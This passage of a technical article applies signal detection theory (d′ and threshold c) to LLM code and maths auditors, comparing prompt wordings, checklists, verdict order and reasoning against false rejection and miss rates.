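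GPT-4o clearly became stricter. Its c fell by 0.83 when it had to explain and by 1.03 under Full, both more than three standard errors of the difference. Its discrimination did not measurably improve. Its d′ hardly changed when it had to explain and was 0.42 lower under Full, where the standard error of the difference is about 0.53. Accuracy on the same programs fell from 85.7% to 63.4%, but the stricter threshold may account for the entire drop, without any loss of ability.

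The results on MBPP, with about 513 programs of each kind, are similar. GPT-4o's c fell from −0.71 with Direct to −1.87 with Direct+Explain. Its d′ rose from 2.14 to 2.45, an increase of less than one standard error of the difference.

The result for Claude is less clear. From Direct to Full, its d′ rose by 0.16, well within the range expected by chance, and its c fell by 0.36, a little under two standard errors. With the 46.0% false rejection rate from Jin and Chen's second set of Full results and the same number of catches, d′ would be 2.46, slightly below Direct, and c would be −1.13. Claude probably became stricter, but these data don't show whether it also became better or worse at distinguishing good code from bad.

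These standard errors are calculated as if each prompt had been tried on different programs. Comparing the prompts' verdicts on each program would allow a more precise test.

### What a perfect catch rate hides

GPT-4o's d′ under the two longer prompts is uncertain because it had no misses in 164 programs, and its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the true rate were 1.8%, a sample of this size would still contain no misses about one time in twenty. Adding 0.5 to the number of misses and 1 to the number of programs amounts to assuming a miss rate of 0.3%. With a miss rate of 1.8%, d′ under Full would be about 1.5 instead of 2.13, and with a rate of one in 10,000 it would be about 3.1.

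The correction also caps H once a model has caught all 164 defects, so every extra false rejection after that lowers d′. This accounts for the whole drop in d′ between Direct+Explain and Full. Full would need a miss rate of about 1 in 1,300 to match Direct's d′ of 2.55, and that rate is too low to measure with 164 defective programs.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran into the same problem with a multiple-choice test on which one model got 97.5% of the questions right. At that level, tiny differences in accuracy become large differences in d′. Cacioli recommends questions hard enough that models get 70% to 85% right.

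### When the bell curves have different widths

Cacioli's main experiment tested the theory's assumptions. Three small open models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Cacioli used the average log-probability a model assigned to the words of its own answer as the "suspicion score", and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

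Raising the temperature changed the threshold and also made the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the answers themselves got worse. One model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Because temperature changes the answers being scored, anyone comparing two audit prompts should keep it fixed.

The assumption of equal widths failed in all 42 conditions. Plotting z(H) against z(F) at many thresholds tests this assumption. If the curves have equal widths, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli's slopes were mostly between 0.5 and 0.85, which means the scores of right answers, the "signal" in this experiment, were more spread out than those of wrong answers.

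With a slope below 1, a stricter threshold lowers d′ even if the model tells good from bad as well as before. At a slope of 0.66, a stricter threshold alone would produce GPT-4o's drop in d′ from 2.55 to 2.13 under Full. Cacioli's slopes come from other models and another task, so they don't establish the slope for code review, but they give another reason not to read that drop as a loss of discrimination. Cacioli treats signal detection theory as a way to measure performance, not as an account of what happens inside a model.

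A better test would ask the model for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 instead of a verdict. Each cut-off then gives a pair of values for H and F, and these pairs form a curve. The area under the curve measures discrimination without assuming that the scores follow bell curves. Another way to compare two prompts is to count the defects each catches at the same low false rejection rate.

Other experiments suggest that the simple version is good enough for large effects. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models to judge whether German texts were written by people or by AI, testing each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Telling a model that 80% of the texts came from AI, instead of 20%, should change only its threshold. On average, c moved by 1.19, while d′ moved by only 0.14 and in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where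 the models didn't give the same answer to nearly every text, c moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in 3. A change in d′ of 0.1 or 0.2 between two prompts therefore doesn't prove closer scrutiny, even in a test large enough to measure it.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern in a safety task that resembles an audit. Thirteen models had to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, under 72 different system prompts (standing instructions that come before a user's request). The average d′ was 2.36 under vague instructions, 2.35 under explicit ones and 2.41 under explicit ones that also said what to do in doubtful cases, while c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36. Clearer instructions made models refuse more often but left their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost unchanged. The evidence on newer models is limited, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini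 3.1 Pro each judged only 28 to 30 requests, while the ten open models judged 850.

Both d′ and c depend on the model, the prompt and the set of items. In Laubrock's tests, changing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average. Gupta and Tanwisuth's estimates of d′ changed when they restricted the requests, and Dong and colleagues note that c depends on a benchmark's particular mix of examples. It is therefore safe to compare two prompts on the same items, but not to compare a d′ from HumanEval with one from another study.

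### Whether the extra catches are worth it

A stricter threshold can still be the right choice. That depends on how common defects are and what each error costs. Let p be the share of defective work among N items, and suppose a team moves from prompt A to prompt B:

- extra defects caught = N × p × (H_B − H_A)
- extra false rejections = N × (1 − p) × (F_B − F_A)

If prompt B catches more defects, the move pays when the cost of a missed defect, divided by the cost of a false rejection, exceeds

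(1 − p)(F_B − F_A) ÷ [p(H_B − H_A)]

Per 1,000 programs, the HumanEval rates (without the 0.5 correction) give:

| Move from Direct to Full | Share defective | Extra defects caught | Extra false rejections | A miss must cost at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 1.2 | 446 | 366 false rejections |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 12.2 | 235 | 19 false rejections |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5% | 0.9 | 93 | 101 false rejections |
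| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50% | 9.1 | 49 | 5 false rejections |

The same prompt can look reasonable on a benchmark where half the items are defective and wasteful in a codebase where defects are rare. If a developer takes ten minutes to dismiss a false finding, the GPT-4o figure at 5% means that the prompt is worthwhile only if a missed defect would create at least 61 hours of work. Some security holes would create more work than that, but most small bugs would not.

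The break-even figure of 366 is uncertain because it depends on the four defects that GPT-4o missed under Direct. Four misses in 164 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 6%, so even if Full misses nothing, the break-even figure could be as low as 150 or higher than 900. Moving from Direct+Explain to Full added 24 false rejections and caught no further defects, so on this evidence the move would not be justified however much worse a missed defect is than a false rejection.

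The formula also shows when each of Collot and colleagues' two judges is the better choice. Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B but wrongly flags 64 more items, so it is better if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a wrongly flagged item. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, but that measure doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is.

Under the equal-width model there is also a best threshold for any given situation:

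c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

If 5% of programs are defective, a miss is as bad as a false rejection, and d′ is 2.55, the best c is about 1.15. Even under Direct, the plain yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o is much stricter, with a c of −0.65. A threshold that strict would be right only if a miss were about 100 times as bad as a false rejection.

Telling the model how rare defects are may not correct this, because Laubrock found that models misjudge how much weight to give such information. When the stated share of AI texts rose from 20% to 80%, models that had not yet been trained as assistants shifted 6% to 51% as much as an ideal judge would, while five of the six trained assistants shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as the ideal. The size of the shift also depended on the phrasing. A team that states a defect rate in the prompt therefore has to measure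 its effect, as with any other change in wording.

### Measuring an audit prompt

The test starts with a set of work already known to be correct or defective, in which the two kinds are otherwise alike. Mazaheri and Mazaheri, who tested how an earlier audit and repair affects a model's next verdict, used 929 correct and 929 incorrect solutions to maths problems, drawn in equal proportions from the same four sources. Without this matching, an auditor could score well by recognising the source. The set does not need the same share of defects as real work, because H and F can be combined with any value of p afterwards.

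The defects should resemble the ones that matter in practice, and some should be hard enough for the auditor to miss. If the auditor misses none of n defects, its true miss rate could still be about 3 ÷ n, so a claim that it misses fewer than 0.5% needs a test with about 600 defects.

It helps to test several wordings of each prompt that ask for the same thing, because wording can greatly change error rates. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check whether citations are real, reports that GPT-5.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.0% to 21.2% with a terser prompt. The ranking of the models barely changed, so a single wording may be enough to choose a model but not to predict its error rates. Mazaheri and Mazaheri used five wordings and found that their main wording, chosen in advance, was unrepresentative more than once.

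At least one version of the audit prompt should reverse the question and ask whether the code contains a defect. Jin and Chen asked whether the code meets the requirement, so "no" always meant rejection, and a model that favours the word "no" would look strict. Dong and colleagues separated reluctance to act from a preference for "no" by also asking whether using a tool was a mistake, so that "no" favoured acting. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "no".

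Auditors should run each prompt several times on every item, at the temperature the audit will use. Mazaheri and Mazaheri took eight samples per item because a small increase in the chance of rejection can't be detected from a single verdict. However, repeated verdicts on one program provide evidence only about that program. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 4,551 usable verdicts on recommendations that had to meet a user's criteria. Because these came from only 19 tasks, they grouped the verdicts by task when estimating the uncertainty of their results.

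A rejection of defective work should also count as a catch only if the finding names the real defect. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of catches named the criterion that the recommendation violated. In their most affected model, false rejections rose from 58% to 96% as the recommendations came with longer accounts of the checks behind them. Catches stayed near 100%, so the catch rate alone would not have shown this change.

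The next step is to read a sample of the "false" rejections, preferably without knowing which prompt produced them. Mazaheri and Mazaheri examined 50 from one model. In 41 the model was wrong, in 8 it had applied a stricter but defensible reading, and in 1 the label was probably mistaken. In one of the 41, the model agreed that 5 trees with 6 lemons a year for 10 years give 300 lemons, then faulted the step for its handling of units. The model had rejected 69% of the correct solutions, and counting only the plainly wrong rejections would lower that rate to about 57%. Only one author read the sample, so the line between wrong and strict is one person's judgement.

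Labels can be wrong even in well-known collections. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports defects in 18 of the original HumanEval reference solutions, 11% of the total. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. One was meant to check whether a date is valid but rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. If Jin and Chen's copies still contained the 15 solutions that give wrong results, and GPT-4o rejected all of them under every prompt, correcting those labels would lower its false rejection rate under Direct from 26% to 19%.

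MBPP has similar faults. *MHPP* (2024) traces 10.6% of GPT-4's errors on MBPP to unclear descriptions and another 8.2% to missing constraints or wrong tests. When a study plants defects in real code, the code may already contain others. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counted correct reports of these older defects as false findings and did not check by hand how often this happened.

Finally, publishing the raw counts behind both error rates for every wording, along with d′ and c, lets readers recalculate the trade-off for their own defect rate and the weight they give each kind of error.

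## Wording the request: order, repair, checklists and earlier context

Jin and Chen's Full prompt increased false rejections for every model they tested. It asks for a YES or NO first, and for an explanation and corrected code only if the answer is NO. This order limits the possible causes of the extra rejections.

### Why the explanation cannot have caused the verdict

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so an audit under the Full prompt runs like this:

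1. The model reads the requirement, the code and the whole request. It assigns a probability to each possible first token, perhaps 70% to NO and 30% to YES, and picks one.
2. If it picked NO, it reads everything again with that NO at the end, and writes the first token of its explanation.
3. It continues one token at a time until the explanation is complete, and then writes the corrected code in the same way.

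No explanation exists when the model picks its verdict. Let x be the requirement and code, q the wording of the request, v the verdict, e the explanation and r the repair. The probability of a whole reply is then

P(v, e, r | x, q) = P(v | x, q) × P(e | x, q, v) × P(r | x, q, v, e)

Only the first factor determines the verdict, and it contains q but not e or r. Because the instruction to explain and repair is part of q, it can make a model reject more code, but the explanation and repair themselves cannot.

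Calling the effect "chain of thought" is therefore misleading. The Full prompt puts the reasoning after the answer, so its results are not evidence that reasoning first harms an audit. Jin and Chen describe their longer prompts as partly "CoT-style", and in 2025 they presented the rise in false rejections as a case where a step-by-step approach makes models worse, in contrast to the gains that Wei and colleagues had found. Those gains came from reasoning before the answer and disappeared when the reasoning came after it.

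The argument holds only if the reply starts with the verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested models that had to choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 models failed to start with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini failed to do so on fewer than 3%. Some models also started with one answer and then reasoned to the other, on up to 5.5% of pairs.

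Forcing an immediate verdict does not solve the problem. On 924 pairs where a model had not started with a verdict, the forced choice changed 89.7% of the time when the two responses swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the model could write its reply first. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model starts with its verdict, which is easy to measure and needs no labelled data.

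The argument also fails for a model that reasons privately before its visible reply, because that reasoning can influence the verdict even if the prompt asks for the verdict first.

### Swapping the verdict and the explanation

Testing the effect of order requires prompts that differ only in whether the verdict or the explanation comes first, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) contains such prompts. The reply has one labelled field for the verdict and another for the explanation, and the verdict-first prompt changes only their order. A verdict-only prompt keeps the explanation field but tells the model to leave it empty.

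*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) swapped the order in a fact-checking task. Models received 500 real-world claims with evidence and had to label each one true or false and justify the label.

| Model | Accuracy, verdict first | Accuracy, justification first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

The differences are all three points or less, and with 500 claims and a single run they could all be due to chance. Only the Llama result fairly tests order in an ordinary model. Qwen had its private reasoning switched on in both conditions, so it could always reason before giving its verdict. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in a blank reply over many steps and can settle any word at any step. It settled its verdict within the first few steps even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

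The task was also fairly easy, because the evidence came with the claim. Order may matter more in an audit that requires several steps. The accuracy figures don't show whether the order shifted errors from one kind to the other.

Devasier then prevented LLaDA from settling its verdict until it had written most of the justification. Accuracy fell from 86.2% with no delay to 71.9% when 90% of the justification had to come first. The model had often reached the right verdict early and then reversed it as its mistakes accumulated. In another test, Devasier set a wrong verdict in advance and let the model write the justification around it. The model justified the wrong verdict in 56% of cases, mostly with faulty logic or invented facts. An ordinary model that gives its verdict first may also justify a wrong one, because the verdict is already part of the text it is continuing.

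### Listing what the code must do

In 2025, Jin and Chen tried two prompts meant to reduce false rejections. Both ask for the reasoning first, and neither asks for a repair. The earlier example of a function that counts words with four or more letters shows how they work.

The Two-Phase Reflective prompt is a checklist that the model writes for itself:

1. Read the requirement and list what the code has to do, including its inputs and outputs, edge cases and any conditions. For the example, the list might be "count words of four or more letters" and "return the count".
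2. Check the code against each obligation and mark it "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied".
3. Decide whether the code fulfils all the essential obligations.

The Behavioral Comparison prompt has the model describe the code before judging it:

1. Summarise what the program should do and its boundary conditions.
2. Read the code and describe what it actually does and how the key steps work. Here, it adds 1 for each word whose length is at least four.
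3. Compare the two descriptions point by point and decide whether they agree.

These are the false rejection rates, in per cent:

| Model | Collection | Direct | Two-Phase Reflective | Behavioral Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 47.6 | 28.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 36.3 | 51.7 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o | QuixBugs | 37.5 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 40.9 | 32.3 | 26.2 |
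| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 33.5 | 30.9 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | QuixBugs | 27.5 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 22.0 | 17.1 | 22.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MBPP | 43.1 | 33.9 | 37.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | QuixBugs | 20.0 | 22.5 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o improved most on HumanEval, where the share of correct programs it accepted rose from 52.4% to 72.0% with the checklist and to 85.4% with the comparison. The first gain is 19.6 percentage points, not 61 as the paper states. On MBPP, the checklist reduced the share it accepted from 63.7% to 48.3%. In Jin and Chen's table, each prompt lowered false rejections in seven of the nine cases. The checklist raised them in the other two, while the comparison raised them in one and left one unchanged. Their text nevertheless says that both prompts beat the direct one for all models and datasets.

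A more serious problem is that this study included no defective code, so the improvement could come from leniency alone. The fall in false rejections on HumanEval, from 47.6% to 14.6%, lowers z(F) by about 1. If the comparison prompt left GPT-4o's discrimination unchanged, z(H) would fall by the same amount. As a rough estimate, that would raise false acceptances from 2.4%, GPT-4o's rate under Direct in the 2026 study, to about 16%.

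Even that could be worthwhile. Among 1,000 changes of which 50 are defective, the team would miss about 7 more defects but avoid about 314 false rejections. The prompt would be worth using unless a missed defect did more harm than about 45 false rejections. We can't tell from these results whether it does, because the 2026 study, which did include defective code, tested a different remedy.

### What makes a good checklist

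*Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which uses model-written checklists to train other models, recommends checklist items that are necessary, cover one thing each and can be checked directly. One of its examples is an instruction to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". "Does the response avoid the word 'travel'?" is a good item, but "Is the response engaging?" is a bad one because the instruction doesn't ask for an engaging response. Checklists can also be faulty because they leave out a constraint, combine several in one item or split the task too finely.

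In an audit, an invented item can cause a false rejection, and a missing one can cause a false acceptance. Invented edge cases may have led GPT-4o to reject correct code on MBPP, where requirements are often a single sentence but the Two-Phase prompt still tells the model to list edge cases. Jin and Chen did not publish an analysis of those lists that could confirm this.

Long lists carry another risk when the code has to pass every item. If a model wrongly fails each satisfied item with probability s, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects correct code with probability

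1 − (1 − s)^k

for a list of k items. With s at 5%, a list of five items produces a false rejection rate of 23%, and a list of eight produces 34%. Most of the checklists in *Soft-SVeRL* have between five and eight items.

The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, however, because one question in a prompt can affect the answer to the next. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked models to rate explanations of why a request had been denied. In a single prompt, the models rated whether the explanation's stated reasons were true, whether changing the facts it cited would get the request allowed, and how good it was overall. The study scored the ratings by how well they separated good explanations from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-6 Luna's rating of overall quality scored 0.94 in the joint prompt but 0.89 when it was the only question, so part of its accuracy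 in the joint prompt came from the question before it.

The same study supports asking about something concrete. When asked whether the reasons were true, the models approved nearly everything, and their ratings barely tracked whether the explanation was faithful, with scores of 0.54 to 0.56. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67.

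### Naming the errors to look for

A prompt can also tell the model what kinds of error to expect. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on step-by-step moral judgments about a picture and a short description. The researchers started with sound reasoning and planted one error in each piece. The error was either an omission, which removed an important step, a contradiction, which reversed an earlier claim, or a hallucination, which added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text.

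Of the three prompts compared, the generic one asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The taxonomy prompt defined the three kinds of error and asked which, if any, was present. The omission-targeted prompt also told the model to check whether a premise needed for the judgment was missing.

| Prompt | Sound reasoning rejected | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
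| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Taxonomy | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Omission-targeted | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

The taxonomy raised the share of omissions caught by 48 points without increasing false rejections. For omissions, d′ rose from 0.35 to 1.65, so the model discriminated better and did not just apply a stricter threshold. The targeted prompt caught 11 points more of the omissions than the taxonomy did, but it caught fewer errors of the other two kinds and rejected half of the sound reasoning. Its d′ for omissions was lower, at about 1.28, so the extra catches came from a stricter threshold. Park and colleagues suggest that the model over-applied the category it had been told to look for.

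The definitions probably helped most with omissions because an omission leaves no faulty text to point to. When the models checked each item in a smaller set five times, they caught contradictions in every run but omissions in only 28.4% of runs. People who read the same reasoning also missed omissions most often.

For code review, a comparable prompt might define the common kinds of defect, such as a missing step or a wrong operator, and state that there may be none. It is unknown whether this would work as well, because moral reasoning about pictures is very different from code. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that people can name only the errors they already suspect, and the errors most in need of an audit may be the ones nobody expected.

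### Writing test cases before the verdict

Tests could make an audit more concrete. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they would also stop models from being swayed by features that don't affect how code runs. The programs came from beginners' contests, with one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. The researchers added comments such as "correct code", claims that an expert or a beginner had written the program, misleading descriptions of the task, random variable names or functions that the program never used.

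All the models tested were affected, even though the prompt asked for reasoning before the verdict. The researchers then tried another procedure with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 200 Python problems. In one request, the model wrote at least three test cases with expected outputs. In the next, it received those tests with the code and worked through them without running the program.

This reduced the effects but did not remove them. The comment "correct code" raised false acceptances by 11.7 points under the original prompt and by 6.7 points with test cases. It increased the acceptance of correct programs by about 8 points under both prompts. The misleading comments raised false rejections by 10.8 points under the original prompt and by 3.3 points with test cases.

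The test cases also made the audit stricter. On programs without any added features, false rejections rose from 20.3% to 36.2%, while false acceptances fell from 36.5% to 30.3%. As a result, c fell from 0.24 to −0.08, a change of more than three standard errors, and d′ fell from 1.18 to 0.87, which could be chance. The added false rejections may occur because a model gets an expected output wrong, or makes a mistake when tracing the code, and then rejects a correct program because of the mismatch. Running the tests on a computer avoids tracing mistakes but not wrong expected outputs.

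### An earlier audit and repair in the same conversation

An automated pipeline often keeps earlier work in the conversation, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether this changes the next audit. They ran three open models on their 929 correct and 929 faulty maths solutions under five wordings of the request, with private reasoning switched off. The solutions come from ProcessBench, a collection of step-by-step solutions that people have checked for errors.

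Before the scored audit, the model saw its own completed audit of a different problem, followed by its corrected solution. The request for the new audit was unchanged, character for character. The reply had to give the verdict first, then at most 40 words of evidence.

A longer conversation might change the results whatever it contains, so the researchers also ran a control in which the earlier exchange was the same length but only asked the model to restate a problem in its own words without solving it. They compared the two versions on 465 of the correct solutions. An earlier audit and repair led to fewer false rejections than the control in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by between 2.8 and 11.5 points.

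With their main wording, the error rates changed as follows from an audit with no earlier conversation to one that followed an audit and repair:

| Model | False rejections | False acceptances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 9.2% → 9.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 9.9% → 11.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 3.1% → 4.3% |

The models became more lenient. The threshold c rose in all 15 combinations, and 13 of the increases remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None of the changes in d′ remained significant, but most were slightly positive, and the test was less sensitive to d′ than to c, so a small gain in discrimination is still possible.

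Leniency helped in this case because false rejections fell by more than false acceptances rose. In the sample described earlier, 41 of the 50 false rejections, all from Ministral, had no merit. Of the 20 complaints about logic, 7 had some merit, but none of the 21 about arithmetic or algebra did, and those two kinds accounted for 97% of the fall in Ministral's false rejections. The same shift would harm an auditor that already accepts too much, and a team that looked only at how many rejections were justified could mistake it for an improvement.

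In Ministral, an audit that reported an error made the next one less strict, which is surprising because earlier research had found that models tend to follow the tone of a conversation. Episodes with a real error and a real correction reduced false rejections by another 4.1 to 5.9 points compared with ordinary episodes. The two Qwen models showed no consistent difference, and in 37 of the 50 error episodes for Qwen3.6-27B, the supposed repair still ended by calling the solution correct. Different parts of the episode seemed to matter for different models, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri do not propose a single cause.

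The effect also does not extend to every model. The researchers started with five and excluded two Gemma models whose false rejection rates did not respond to any change in how they framed the task. An earlier audit and repair made no clear difference to the smaller Gemma and raised the false rejections of Gemma-4-31B by 1.6 points. The effect persisted with reasoning switched on in the two models that the researchers tested that way. Starting every audit in a new conversation avoids the effect, while anyone whose pipeline reuses a conversation needs to measure its error rates with the earlier work in place.

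### Telling the model to be strict, or that it will have to repair

Some prompts in the framing test directly tried to shift the threshold for rejecting a solution. The lenient prompt said that errors were very rare in such solutions and that reviewers were criticized more for false alarms than for missed errors. It lowered false rejections by 13.9 points for Ministral and 4.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B. The 1.8-point drop for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could have been due to chance. A strict prompt raised that model's false rejections by 12.3 points, and simply restating the task raised them by 6.8.

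Telling a model to be lenient may therefore do little, even when the same model responds strongly to being told to be strict. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a finished audit and repair reduced false rejections by 3.6 points compared with the harmless exchange, twice as much as the explicit instruction did. These framing tests cover only correct solutions, so they do not measure how many more defects a model would miss when told to be lenient.

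Mazaheri and Mazaheri also used this method to examine how the prospect of a repair affects the audit. They point out that Jin and Chen's Full prompt asks for the audit and the repair in one reply, so its effect could come from the prospect of repairing or from the different output format. In their own test, they kept the format the same and added one sentence telling the model what would happen after the audit.

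Whether the model itself or another model would do the repair made less than half a point of difference. Qwen3.6-27B's rate of wrong rejections was 2.8 to 3.2 points higher when it would have to repair only the solutions it rejected than when it would have to write a repair whatever its verdict. A model trying to avoid work would have rejected fewer in the first case. The Full prompt contains the same kind of condition, which may account for a small part of its effect. Telling the model that a repair would follow did not reliably improve discrimination. In the two Qwen models, all 13 statistically significant changes in d′ were decreases. The only significant increase came from Ministral, when it would have to write a repair whatever its verdict.

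## Letting the model reason before it decides

Under Jin and Chen's longer prompts, the model gave its explanation after its verdict, so the explanation could not affect the verdict. Reasoning before the verdict can make it better or worse. Some models reason first only when the prompt asks them to. Developers train others, known as reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before the visible reply. Users can often switch this off or set how much effort the model puts into it. A team can also train its own auditor on examples that contain both reasoning and verdicts.

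Most comparisons find that judges are more accurate when they reason before deciding. The evidence against reasoning comes mainly from security review and from audits that can tolerate very few false rejections.

### Gains in checking maths and choosing between answers

Mazaheri and Mazaheri repeated part of their audit-and-repair study with private reasoning switched on in the two Qwen models. In audits with no earlier conversation, Qwen3.6-27B's rate of rejecting correct maths solutions fell from 18.5% to 6.3%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's fell from 23.2% to 5.9%. The models wrote about 18 times as much text with reasoning on.

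Mazaheri and Mazaheri conclude that reasoning makes these models much better auditors. But these rates cover only correct solutions, so they may have fallen partly because the models became more lenient. If leniency explained the whole fall, with no change in how well the models tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, false acceptances would have risen from 9.2% to about 24% in the 27B model and from 9.9% to about 32% in the 35B model. The two runs also had different limits on reply length, and a few replies were cut off.

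An earlier audit and repair still made the models more lenient, with no measurable change in discrimination. Compared with the harmless exchange, it lowered the false rejection rate by 1.3 points in one model and 1.1 in the other. These drops are between a sixth and a fifth of the rate with no earlier conversation, about the same proportion as without reasoning. With reasoning, however, the added leniency did not measurably improve balanced accuracy, probably because there were few false rejections left to remove.

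Tests in which the model has to choose the better of two answers give clearer evidence of better discrimination. A judge cannot do well on such a test by being strict or lenient, because it has to pick one answer. Jayarao and colleagues tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and showed them each pair in both orders. These are the accuracies of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. The rubric is a short written standard for a good answer, which the researchers added to the prompt when the model did not reason.

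| Type of question | No reasoning | No reasoning, with rubric | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Maths and code reasoning | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Reasoning made little difference on easy chat questions but helped considerably on hard ones, where it changed 22.5% of the judgements from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. On safety questions, the rubric helped more than reasoning did. The gap was even larger for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy rose from 71.6% to 84.5% with the rubric but only to 71.7% with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because safety judgements depend on a policy. A model that does not know what the policy counts as a good refusal cannot work it out by reasoning for longer.

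Reasoning also helped in other languages. On a 20% sample of M-RewardBench, which covers 23 languages and variants, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 75.57% to 84.45%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on hard chat and safety questions with or without reasoning, so reasoning is not enough when a model is too weak for the task.

With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model used only 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as without it, far less than the factor of 18 above. Jayarao and colleagues counted all the computation, including that used to read the question and both answers, whereas Mazaheri and Mazaheri counted only the text the model wrote, and their baseline reply was very short.

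### Consistency and reasoning effort

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges of different sizes without needing labels. They took 650 questions with six answers each, asked the judge to compare every pair of answers in both orders, and counted how often switching the order changed which answer it preferred. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version.

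When the researchers asked for a verdict alone, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy pairs. Llama 3.1 8B contradicted itself on 36.4% of them, up from 22.1% with an explanation first. On the hard pairs, only 7 judges became less consistent, and 6 became more consistent. DeepSeek-V3 contradicted itself on 34.9% of the hard pairs, down from 46.7% with an explanation first.

A judge can make the same mistake in both orders, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Across the 13 judges, however, the less consistent ones also made more errors on questions with known answers. Some judges, such as DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, so they may still have done some reasoning when the written explanation was removed.

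Feng and colleagues also tried the low, medium and high reasoning settings of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its consistency improved with more reasoning effort, but they call the improvement minor. Having a judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers helped more, reducing contradictions by 16.1%. A judge that starts afresh with each pair may change its standard without showing this in its reasoning. The result on reasoning effort comes from one 2025 model and may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, which reason for much longer.

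### When false rejections have to be rare

Accuracy and consistency don't show how an auditor performs when it must accept nearly all acceptable work. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) studied this case at Apple in *Reasoning's Razor*. They argue that a filter that wrongly blocks 10% of harmless requests would drive users away, so such filters often have to keep that rate below 1%.

They studied two kinds of audit. In safety classification, the model decides whether a user's message, or another model's response to one, is unsafe. In hallucination detection, it receives a question, a reference text and an answer, and decides whether the reference text supports the answer. The test material came from nine safety collections and six hallucination collections, and the auditors were of three kinds:

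- five ordinary models, Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion
- three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1
- three models trained for the task, a Llama 3 8B for safety and two Lynx models for hallucinations

The researchers ran each model in two modes: Think On, where it wrote its reasoning before giving a label, and Think Off, where it gave the label immediately. For Think Off, they gave the reasoning models an empty block where the reasoning would normally go.

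In both modes, Chegini and colleagues looked at the probability the model gave to each label, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe", at the moment of choosing. This gave every item a suspicion score between 0 and 1. They calculated accuracy with the cut-off at 0.5. They then raised the cut-off until the model rejected no more than 1% of the acceptable items, and measured recall, the share of defective items that it still caught. These are averages over the collections, in per cent, from Think Off to Think On:

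| Model | Audit | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, trained for safety | Safety | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 |
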